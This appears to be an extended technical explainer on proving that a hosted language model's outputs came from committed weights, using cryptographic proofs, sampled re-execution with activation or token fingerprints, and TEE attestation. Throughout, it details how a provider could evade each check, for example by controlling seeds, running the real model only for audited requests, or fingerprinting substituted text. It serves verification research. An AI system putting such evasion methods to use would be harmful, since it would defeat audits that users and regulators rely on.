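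The verifier picks two random numbers, say *r* = (5, 2), and multiplies both sides by them. On the left, *Xr* is (9, 17), and multiplying that by *W* gives (873, 1647). On the right, *Yr* is also (873, 1647), so the product passes the check. If the provider had reported 70 instead of 69, the right side would have been (875, 1647), and the verifier would have seen that the two sides differ.

For matrices this small, the test takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product. In general, for matrices with *n* rows and columns, the test takes about 3*n*² multiplications and the ordinary method takes *n*³. The test therefore saves work on large matrices. At *n* = 4,096, it takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

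The provider must not know *r* in advance. If it did, it could change 147 to 149 and 69 to 64, and the first number on the right would still be 873. If the verifier picks *r* after the provider has fixed its answer, a row with a wrong entry can pass for at most one value of the random number that multiplies that entry, whatever the other random number is. If the verifier draws each number from two billion possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most one in two billion.

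The verifier needs the matrix *W* for Freivalds' test, which rules it out for secret weights. Many proof systems instead use *sumcheck*, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as one of three building blocks that recur in proofs of neural networks, along with commitments and lookup tables. Suppose the provider claims that the top-left entry of the product is 147, which is 12 × 1 + 45 × 3. Draw a straight line through the two weights, with height 12 at *t* = 0 and 45 at *t* = 1, and another through the two inputs, 1 and 3. Multiplying the lines gives

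$$g(t) = (12+33t)(1+2t) = 12+57t+66t^2.$$

The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The provider sends *g*.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 12 + 135 = 147.
3. The verifier picks a random *t*, say 4, and works out that *g*(4) = 1296.
4. The provider reveals the height of the weights' line at 4, which is 144, and proves that this value agrees with the commitment.
5. The verifier works out the height of the inputs' line at 4, which is 9, and checks that 144 × 9 = 1296.

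A provider that claimed 150 would have to send a different quadratic in the first step. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of *t*, so the last step would almost certainly expose the false claim. The verifier checks only one number, 144, against the commitment instead of both weights. For longer sums, each round of questions halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

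The verifier doesn't have to be online for any of this. The provider can compute each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't learn the number before fixing its claims. But it can privately try false claims until one happens to produce a hash that lets it pass, so the chance of success per attempt has to be extremely small. Solberg (2026) puts the error of *Sable*, a system for proving answers from large language models, at 2<sup>−103</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>31</sup>. That figure includes the effect of a puzzle that requires the provider to compute about a billion hashes per attempt.

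The exchange also shows why sumcheck alone isn't zero-knowledge. Anyone who knows the inputs 1 and 3 can work out both weights from *g*, because *g*(0) is 12 × 1 and *g*(1) is 45 × 3. When the sum covers thousands of weights, each proof reveals much less, but the leaks add up. Zero-knowledge systems hide these values behind random masks. *Sable* doesn't, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. *Sable* therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

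### Turning a language model into whole numbers

A zero-knowledge proof establishes exact relations between whole numbers, but language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of addition can change the result. The provider therefore has to replace the model with a version that has one correct answer at every step.

Kang and colleagues did this with an 8-bit quantized model. They replaced the spacing between its levels, normally a floating-point number, with a fraction such as 1/50. A proof's constraints consist of additions and multiplications, so the provider supplies the result of a division and proves that it is correct. To show that 147 divided by 50 is 2 with 47 left over, the provider proves that 50 × 2 + 47 = 147 and that 47 lies between 0 and 49.

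The numbers in these systems wrap around at a large prime, like the hours on a clock. If the prime were 101, 147 and 46 would count as the same number, and a dishonest provider could pass one off as the other. *Sable* uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which keeps the arithmetic fast. But adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can give 537 million, and some other steps get closer to the limit. Solberg therefore has the provider prove bounds showing that no value has wrapped around. These bounds have to be exactly right. In one of Solberg's tests, a forged value changed every token that a small model generated. The verifier rejected it, but would have accepted it if one check had been slightly looser.

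Some steps in a language model don't reduce to additions and multiplications. *Softmax* uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, and *GELU* is a curve that a network applies to each neuron's total. For these steps, both sides agree on a table of inputs and outputs. One row of a GELU table might pair 1.000 with 0.841. The provider then proves that every pair it used appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 rows. The average error for GELU was 0.026%. In tests with three models and two collections of text, the tables changed how well the models predicted the text by less than 0.01%.

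The model's random choices also need to be fixed. Gong and colleagues describe a public, committed seed that determines every choice, so the same weights and input always give the same output. A provider that picks its own seed could try many and commit to the one that gives the answer it prefers. *Sable* derives the seed from a number that the client sends, which leaves only one valid answer to each input. The provider could still try for a different answer by changing a word in any part of the input that it writes itself, such as hidden instructions, unless it had to commit to that part in advance too.

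The last difficulty is size, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value. For 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups. The data doesn't fit in the memory of a GPU or its host computer, so the program works through the model one layer at a time.

Wang goes further and makes separate proofs for each layer. Let *B*<sub>ℓ</sub> be a commitment to the values that leave layer ℓ. The proof for that layer shows that its weights belong under the model's published Merkle root, and that they turn the values in *B*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> into those in *B*<sub>ℓ</sub>. A chain of hashes holds the layers together:

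$$c_\ell = H(c_{\ell-1},\; B_\ell,\; \ell).$$

Each layer's output commitment has to be the next layer's input commitment, so the provider can't swap the values in between. Several machines can work on different layers at once, which shortens the wait. A verifier could save time by checking only some of the layers, but would miss any tampering in the others. Wang warns that the verifier must choose the layers after the provider has published its commitments, because a provider that knew the choice could cheat in the rest.

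### What a proof costs

Before 2022, researchers had produced such proofs only for small networks that classify tiny images, such as handwritten digits. Kang and colleagues proved inference for MobileNet v2, which classifies ordinary photographs. The proved version had the right label among its top five predictions 79% of the time, and checking a proof took 10 seconds on ordinary hardware.

Later systems produced proofs for language models. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues. It used a single GPU, and the proof was under 200 KB. Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT* took 21.8 seconds without a GPU to produce a 101 KB proof for the much smaller GPT-2, apparently with an input of only 32 tokens.

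| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| NanoZK, 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | About 14 min (projected) | 83 KB | About 6 min (projected) |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 21 s |

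The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which ran the system as a baseline. The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Wang measured complete NanoZK layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width. One layer of that width took 94 seconds on a processor, and Wang projected the remaining figures for a GPU. The projected proving time falls to about two minutes with twelve GPUs.

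Solberg calculates that *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, after adjusting for model size and token count. Some of that gain comes from a newer GPU. Xia and colleagues also list a commercial prover, Attestable, at 53 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model, which is close to *Sable*'s rate.

The newer proofs are much larger. zkLLM and NanoZK build their commitments from elliptic curves, which keeps proofs small but requires arithmetic on roughly 256-bit numbers. *Sable* and FlashProve use hashes and 31-bit and 64-bit numbers, which GPUs process much faster. A 135 MiB proof is impractical to send with every chat message, though an auditor could handle one. Solberg hopes to send a smaller proof instead, which would show that the checking program accepted the large one. So far he has built only parts of this.

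Proving time per token also depends heavily on how much text a proof covers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran a system called DeepProve on GPT-2 with 16 tokens of text, and each proof took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. Going from 4 tokens to 32 increased the time only about 1.8-fold, so most of the time for a short proof is fixed. For long texts, the time per token starts to rise again because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. *Sable* took 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, slightly more than four times as long as for 4,096.

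### Compared with ordinary inference

Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed to run the same model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for *Sable*, but that comparison uses Solberg's own program for running the whole-number model, which isn't the fastest way to serve Qwen2.5. On the same GPU, standard 8-bit software read a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds, so the 92.5-second proof took about 200 times as long. Writing new text is much slower than reading a prompt, so the ratio would be lower for long answers.

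Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but until very recently, provers did not use the specialised circuits that do it fastest. Provers also have to commit to all the intermediate values, which ordinary inference throws away, and move them in and out of memory.

The overhead is less forbidding in dollar terms. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, based on public GPU prices. That is too much for casual chat but trivial for a medical or legal decision. Gong and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the provider answers immediately and produces a proof later only if an auditor selects that request. If a proof costs 50 times as much as inference, proving 1% of requests would add about 50% to the provider's computing bill. This works only if the provider saves the seed and the input and doesn't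 know in advance which requests the auditor will pick.

To check a FlashProve proof, the verifier needs only a laptop-class processor, the proof and a 6.5 MB commitment. Checking takes longer than the model takes to process the request, but rerunning the request on Maverick would require several expensive GPUs and, for a secret model, weights that the verifier isn't allowed to have.

### What a valid proof leaves open

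The proof shows only that an answer came from the weights the provider committed to. If the toy provider had committed to the cheaper model from the start, every answer from it would come with a valid proof. Whoever inspected the weights therefore has to confirm that the commitment matches them. This is easy with *Sable*, whose commitment is a Merkle root that anyone can recompute from public weights. When the weights are secret, outsiders can learn from the proofs alone only that the weights haven't changed, as with Tinfoil's root hash for a secret model.

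The proof also covers the rounded, whole-number model, which can differ noticeably from the original. Given the same preceding text, *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5 and the 16-bit original had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, two texts written by always taking the most likely token would diverge after about seven tokens on average. The rounded versions of Qwen3 models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve starts from a 4-bit release of Maverick. According to Solberg, that release's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

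An inspector who has tested only the original model would also have to test the rounded version, for the same reasons that apply to quantized copies. The provider has to serve the rounded version too, because it often couldn't prove answers from the floating-point model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove this restriction by proving answers from unmodified floating-point software, including random sampling. This currently takes a lot of computation (450 seconds of GPU time for one proof with a 0.6-billion-parameter model), and part of the argument that the method hides the weights is unfinished.

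Two systems that both prove "inference" can prove different things. Solberg notes that by default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one after up to 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely choice. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as a shorter reply. *Sable* covers every generated token, the sampling, and the rule for when to stop.

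*Sable*'s completeness has a small gap, because its arithmetic has no defined result if certain values get too large. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 long sequences designed to trigger one. But someone who knew the weights could search for one, and a provider could refuse to answer by claiming to have hit one. If the weights are open, the client can check that claim.

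Gong and colleagues point out that a valid proof shows the output is correct for the committed weights, but not how much computing the provider did to produce it, so a model could take much less computing to run than its declared size suggests. This matters more to customers who pay for size than to an inspector who wants to know what the weights do. For the same reason, such proofs can't measure computing power for a treaty that limits it.

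The proof system also depends on correct code. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove FlashProve's protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast everyday verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A mistake in the verifier is more dangerous than one in the prover, because it could let a false proof through. A mistake in the prover can't do that if the verifier is sound, since soundness has to hold even against provers that cheat on purpose, but it could leak the weights. Unlike a chip in the provider's building, the verifier is a program that users can read, rewrite and run on their own machines.

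These systems also assume that certain problems are hard to solve. *NanoZK* assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash or solve the discrete logarithm problem behind its elliptic curves, though a large quantum computer could do the latter. *Sable* relies on hashes, which Xia and colleagues consider plausibly safe against quantum computers, but its security analysis treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is. In October 2026, an AI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. Neither system's stated assumptions include this conjecture, but that doesn't settle whether the refutation could lead to faster attacks on hash functions or elliptic curves.

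## Can re-running a sample of the work expose a substitution?

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can avoid the computation needed for a cryptographic proof by repeating a small part of the provider's work and comparing the results. The provider records every answer in a form it can't change later, and the verifier picks some records at random and recomputes them on the trusted copy. The sample comes from answers that users have already received, so the provider has no special test prompts to recognise.

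Suppose the provider uses another model for a fraction *f* of its answers, and the verifier checks *n* of them. If a check always exposes a substituted answer, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a provider cheats on 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. A sample of 300 works as well for a billion answers as for a hundred thousand. Reaching 95% takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction of answers the provider cheats on, so an inspector would need three million checks if the provider cheated on one answer in a million. An inspector worried about rare, dangerous requests would do better to draw most of the sample from requests of that kind.

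Checks can also miss a substitution. If a check exposes a substituted answer with probability *d*, then *fd* replaces *f* in the formula. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches a substituted answer only 1% of the time. An auditor still has a 95% chance of detecting the cheating with about 3,000 checks.

### Why the commitment has to come first

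If the provider could hand over its records after the verifier had chosen the sample, it could serve everyone with a cheaper model, then run the inspected model on only the 300 sampled requests and submit perfect records.

The provider can put its records into a Merkle tree and publish the root before the verifier chooses which records to check. Each record contains the input, the output, the random seed and any other evidence the check needs. The provider must then produce each chosen record with its path to the root. An answer written after the root was published would not match it, so the provider cannot change its answers once it knows which records will be checked.

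The provider also mustn't be able to predict which work will be re-run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that checking while the service is running can reveal how often the verifier checks and what it checks, which lets a provider cheat where checks are less likely. The paper recommends waiting to check until all the commitments are in.

The records also have to contain the text users received. Otherwise the provider could send users the cheaper model's text and log the inspected model's. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a gateway that logs everything leaving the inference server and blocks any output without a matching input. Their design protects a company against an attacker who has taken over one of its servers, so they can assume that the company's log and verification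 server can be trusted. An inspector who suspects the company can't assume this, and would need someone outside the company to run the gateway, or users to compare the log with the answers they received.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

Recomputed text often differs from the original for harmless numerical reasons, so many protocols compare *activations*, the values inside the network, and allow for small differences. Storing all the activations would take too much space. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the last layer's activations fill 262 KB for every 32 tokens.

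*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the record the provider stores to 258 bytes. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last layer, which rounding affects least. It then finds a polynomial that passes through them and stores only the coefficients.

A version with two values shows how this works. Suppose the largest values are 40 at position 2 and 31 at position 5. The straight line through those points is

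$$y = 46 - 3x,$$

so the provider stores 46 and −3. The verifier runs the trusted copy on the same text and finds its own largest values. If they are also at positions 2 and 5, the line gives 40 and 31, which the verifier compares with its own numbers. If they are at positions 1 and 7, the line gives 43 and 25, which will probably not match what the verifier found there.

The verifier can re-run an answer faster than the provider wrote it, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished text in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times.

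TOPLOC first counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, meaning they differ noticeably in size. It rejects the fingerprint if the count exceeds 38.

| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Routine for calculating attention | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
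| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Model | At least 125 |

Harmless and harmful changes gave widely separated results, and Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. But they chose the cutoffs after looking at some of the same results, so this is weaker evidence than a test on fresh data. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect slight retraining to be much harder to detect than substitution of a different model. An inspector may care a lot about slight retraining, since it could remove a refusal without changing much else.

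Activation-DiFR, a more sensitive fingerprint by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. It could distinguish 4-bit copies from the originals with as few as two tokens.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model partly on computers with untrusted owners. Validators could check work up to 100 times faster than the owners had produced it. They rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones, and the owners didn't know which batches the validators would check.

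### A matching fingerprint doesn't show which model wrote the text

A provider can write an answer with a cheap model, or by hand, and then run the text through the named model. This produces genuine activations and therefore a genuine fingerprint. The verifier's copy computes the same values from the same text, so the check passes. Karvonen and colleagues call a pass evidence of "reconstructability" as opposed to "generation authenticity". Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this kind of substitution.

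Suppose the inspected model always refuses a certain request. The provider could use another model to answer it, then run the inspected model over that answer to produce the fingerprint. The inspector would find a matching fingerprint even though the inspected model would never have written the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that the trick makes little financial sense, because the provider still has to run the correct model over the whole text. Their own figures weaken the argument a little, because if reading is three to five times as efficient as writing, a provider that uses a very cheap model to write the text could still save money. A provider that wants a different answer may also not mind paying extra.

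To show that the model produced the text, a verifier must check how the system chose each token. *INTELLECT-2* lists such a check separately from its check on the computation.

### Comparing tokens chosen with the same seed

If the verifier knows the random seed, it can work out which token the named model should have picked at each step. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this check Token-DiFR.

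Many systems pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose that after "cold and", the model gives "wet" a score of 2.00 and "dry" a score of 1.50, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.10 and 1.20. The totals are 2.10 and 2.70, so the answer continues with "dry". On the verifier's machine, rounding might change the totals to 2.11 and 2.69, which still gives "dry". If the provider had returned "wet", its total would have been 0.58 below the winner's, far more than rounding explains. The check uses this gap as its measure:

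$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Here ℓ is a token's score, *g* its random number, *T* the temperature and *t* the token the provider returned. The gap is zero when the verifier and provider pick the same token. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

In tests with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of the tokens from honest runs matched the re-run exactly. Where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible. Text from another source would therefore be very hard to pass off as the model's own. If an answer complied with a request the inspected model would have refused, the re-run should show large gaps almost immediately.

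The check also distinguished 4-bit quantized copies from 16-bit originals within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC here counts only cutoffs that flag at most 1% of honest batches. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model mostly picks the same tokens as the original and only the few that differ provide evidence. The test needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache, where the model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens.

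Differences between machines make the test less sensitive. When the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from two types of GPU, detecting the 4-bit copy took a few thousand tokens, and the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. One widely used inference program differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, even though it was running the right model. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main results for this model and say that users have to decide whether to accept such differences.

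Averaging over batches of several thousand tokens can also hide a single changed decision. Replacing "deny" with "approve" in one answer would hardly affect the average. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also consider a rule that flags individual tokens that an honest run would have been very unlikely to produce. That would catch most such replacements, but not where the two words were nearly tied. In those cases, the provider can choose whichever word it prefers and let the model continue from there.

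Rinberg and colleagues measured how much of this freedom remains under their checks, because a thief could use it to smuggle out a model's weights inside ordinary answers. They estimate that the checks would lengthen such a theft from about one day to more than 200. That leaves the thief very little room, but a provider may need to exploit only one near tie to change a decision.

As with cryptographic proofs, the provider must not be able to choose the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend letting customers set the seed with each request, which vLLM already supports.

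Even a perfect match doesn't show which model drafted the text. Song points out that a provider may use a small model to draft the text and the named model to check it, which is legitimate if every token in the final text complies with the sampling rule. Many services use this technique, called speculative decoding, to save time. It makes no difference to an inspector, because the text is the one the inspected model would have produced.

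### Running the named model only for the checks

At temperature 0, the verifier doesn't need a seed, so anyone with the weights can already test an open-weight service by sending it temperature-0 requests. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests and a worse one for all others.

Checks that collect evidence after the answer has been sent have the same weakness. In *SVIP* (2024), the provider returns a compressed version of the model's last-layer values. The user feeds this into a small test that the platform has trained only on the named model, so other models should fail. Liu (2026) argues in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that if the user requests these values after receiving the answer, the provider can serve everyone a substitute and run the named model only to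 respond to the test.

Liu instead has the provider commit to the model's features beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates a layer's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts or patterns. For each token, the provider records the 32 most active features, puts the records into a Merkle tree and sends the root with the answer. The root also covers hashes of the input and output, so the user knows which answer it belongs to. The verifier then requests the features at random positions and compares them with reference values that the real model produced on 96 test prompts, so it doesn't have to run the model itself.

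The comparison gives a score, and Liu set the cutoff at 1.51, the highest score in 112 honest runs with Qwen3-1.7B. The lowest score from any substitute was 4.19, from a smaller Qwen model that Liu had trained to imitate the larger one's features. Liu tested models of up to 9 billion parameters but didn't test substitutes whose weights had all been retrained for the purpose.

In a trial with 11 substitutes, an SVIP-style check missed all of them and Liu's caught all of them. This comparison overstates the difference, because the provider ran the named model for every SVIP-style test but committed to the substitute's features in Liu's. If it had run the named model alongside the substitute and committed to the genuine features, it would have passed Liu's check too. Committing first still helps, because the provider would have to do this for every request, not just the few that the verifier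 tests. In Liu's set-up, doing so took 97% as long as honest service. This removes most of the financial motive, but a provider that wants different answers could still pay to run both models.

Checking tokens against the seed closes this gap if the log contains the text that users received. Running the named model in parallel then can't hide a substitute whose words differ from the ones the named model would have picked.

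### Checking a model whose weights are secret

Song notes that customers of a closed service can't recompute its outputs because they lack the weights, the full input (including any hidden instructions), and the seed. Either someone else has to do the checking, or the provider has to do it in a way that others can trust.

AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues, recomputes parts of the model inside a TEE on the provider's premises. It divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. For each request, the provider saves the activations passed between blocks and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks a block. The TEE loads that block's weights and saved input, checks them against the hashes, recomputes the output and compares it with the saved output. The TEE never has to hold the whole model at once, so an ordinary processor with 16 GB of protected memory is enough, and the GPUs don't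 need a confidential mode.

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, saving and hashing the activations made inference take 4% to 15% longer and used about 1 to 4 MB per request. Checking one block took 6 to 27 seconds.

Checking one random block gives good evidence against a provider that replaces the whole model, but not against one that alters a few layers. Llama-3.1-8B has eight blocks of four layers each. If the provider changes only one block, a check of an affected request finds the change one time in eight. If 1% of requests are affected, 300 checks would catch the provider with a probability of 31%, compared with 95% if it replaced the whole model on those requests.

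Numerical tolerance is a more serious problem. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to the saved activations that would alter a model's output. In 16-bit arithmetic, many of these changes were no larger than the rounding errors in an honest run, so no cutoff could reliably separate the two. In 32-bit arithmetic, which Jin and colleagues consider the minimum precision for checking inference, the rounding errors were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller. Their default setting was 16-bit, so the secure version may have higher overheads than those given above. They add that a provider would rarely have time to find a suitable change while a user waits, but they don't count this as a guarantee. AFTUNE also recomputes only the layers, not the random choice of tokens, so by itself it seems unable, like TOPLOC, to show that the named model generated the text rather than just processed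 it.

Guo and colleagues use proofs instead of a trusted copy. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. While answering, the server commits to the scores from which it picked each token. For an audited request, it then proves how far those scores are from the ones the committed model would give in exact arithmetic. The scheme reduced throughput by only about 1%. But Guo and colleagues assume that the provider wants to save money, which excludes providers that spend extra computing to serve a different model. They also assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests.

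Song proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation and randomly chosen tokens within each answer. The default setting takes 315 samples, and an answer can pass even if just under half of its tokens break the sampling rule. Lowering that limit to 10% of tokens takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even at the lower limit, the provider could change a single crucial word and still pass.

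### Cost and trust compared with attestation and full proofs

| Method | Extra work for the provider | Work for the verifier | What the verifier needs or has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-matched tokens | Keeping a log | One pass over each sampled text | A copy of the weights, and an honest log |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token | One pass over each sampled text | A copy of the weights |
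| AFTUNE | 4–15% more time per request | 6–27 seconds per block | A processor's TEE |
| Liu's feature records | At most 2.1% more time, in batches of 32 | Comparing numbers | Reference values from the real model |
| Attestation with GPUs | Under 1% to 39% of throughput | Checking signatures | TEEs in the processor and the GPU |
| FlashProve | About 72 times the GPU time of inference | 21 seconds | Correct proof software |

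For open-weight models, seed-matched checking gives the most assurance for the resources it takes, because anyone can hold the weights, the provider needs no special hardware, and the check covers the text itself. A company with secret weights would have to give a copy to an outside verifier, and it may consider that riskier than any substitution. If the company runs the checks itself, they are useful for finding faults and intruders but prove little to anyone who distrusts it. AFTUNE avoids handing over the weights but brings back the problem of relying on a TEE in a building that the company controls.

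Sampling also detects a substitution only after the provider has sent the answer. This may be enough to deter a company that sells millions of answers and would lose its customers if a check exposed it. It gives much less protection to someone who has to act on a single answer before it can be checked.

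## How can an inspection result be tied to weights that stay secret?

When a company keeps its weights secret, a published hash lets users check that the model hasn't changed, but not how it behaves. To show how it behaves, someone with access to the weights has to test them and attach the result to the hash.

The company may fear that its weights will leak, and the inspector may want to keep the tests secret because a company that knows them can train its model to pass. The user, who sees neither, wants to know that the model now answering is the one that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company and the inspector both send their files to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither can look into.

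### From a secret test to a public record

The procedure has two stages, one for the test and one for later use:

1. A TEE starts from published software, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation report containing that key.
2. The company and the inspector each check the report. The company then encrypts its weights so that only this TEE can read them, and the inspector does the same with the test questions and the program that scores the answers.
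3. The TEE decrypts and hashes both, then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the hashing or signing.
4. The TEE signs the overall result together with the two hashes, publishes this record in a public log and shuts down.
5. To serve customers, the company sends the encrypted weights to a second TEE, which has fetched the record from the log. This TEE hashes the weights and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the record.
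6. The user checks the second TEE's report, sends an encrypted prompt, and receives the answer with a signed statement about where it came from.

With *M* for the weights, *T* for the tests and scoring program, *R* for the result, *p* for the prompt and *x* for the response, the two signed records are

$$A_{\text{test}} = \mathrm{Sign}(H(M),\, H(T),\, R), \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = \mathrm{Sign}(H(M),\, p,\, x,\, R).$$

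The audit record and the record of a model's answer both contain the hash of the weights, which links the answer to the audit. A user who gets a harmful answer can also take the record of that answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

In the toy example, the inspected weights have the root 73. Suppose the tests hash to 44 and the model refuses nine of ten dangerous requests. The log then contains a signed record of 73, 44 and 9/10. If the company later sends the second TEE a cheaper model with the hash 18, the TEE shuts down.

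The design has a weak spot when a model is too big for the TEE. The TEE can first round the model's weights to make a smaller copy, then sign a record linking the hashes of the copy and the original. The company can then have the copy tested and serve the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's result as a valid approximation, but as Kaya's comparisons showed, a 4-bit copy may refuse requests at a different rate from the original.

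### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B without a GPU in an AWS Nitro Enclave, a type of isolated virtual machine offered by Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, XSum consists of news articles to summarize, and ToxicChat contains real users' messages, some meant to provoke toxic replies.

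| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit copy | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores, 4-bit copy | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores, 4-bit copy | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU, so it understates the enclave's cost.)

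Most of this overhead came from running without a GPU, which is no longer necessary. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in confidential mode. Running MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with hashing and signing, and 7.73 minutes without. Hashing and signing therefore add very little time to a test of this size, though the comparison leaves out any slowdown from confidential mode, which was on in both runs.

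Signing individual answers can add more delay. When Chantasantitam and colleagues signed a single answer, the job took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the program had to hash 15 GB of weights. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash for every answer, which should avoid most of this delay.

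### Chains of signed properties

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit* (a separate proposal, despite the name), traces the general idea to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. They argued for *property attestation*, in which the verifier receives evidence that the program has some property, such as meeting a security standard, and not just the program's hash.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to machine learning. It uses separate TEEs to sign different facts. One signs the make-up of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women. Another signs a record that a particular training run on that data produced a particular model. A third signs the model's scores for accuracy, fairness and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. A fourth signs each input and output together with the model's hash.

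The verifier joins these records wherever their hashes match. For example, one model that Duddu and colleagues trained predicts from a photograph whether a person is under 30. A user could establish that a prediction came from the model with a certain hash, and that this model was 80.81% accurate on a test set with another hash. The user would still need a reason to think the test set was good, because in *Laminator* the provider supplies it. Duddu and colleagues therefore add certificates in which trusted organisations can vouch for a test set or for where data came from.

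*Laminator* ran only on CPUs, and its largest model had 14.7 million parameters. Asokan's slides, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, report that signing a test result adds at most 0.35% extra time. Chantasantitam and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, extended the method to language models. Unlike *Attestable Audits*, neither system is designed to keep the tests secret from the provider.

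### Proving the score without trusting a chip

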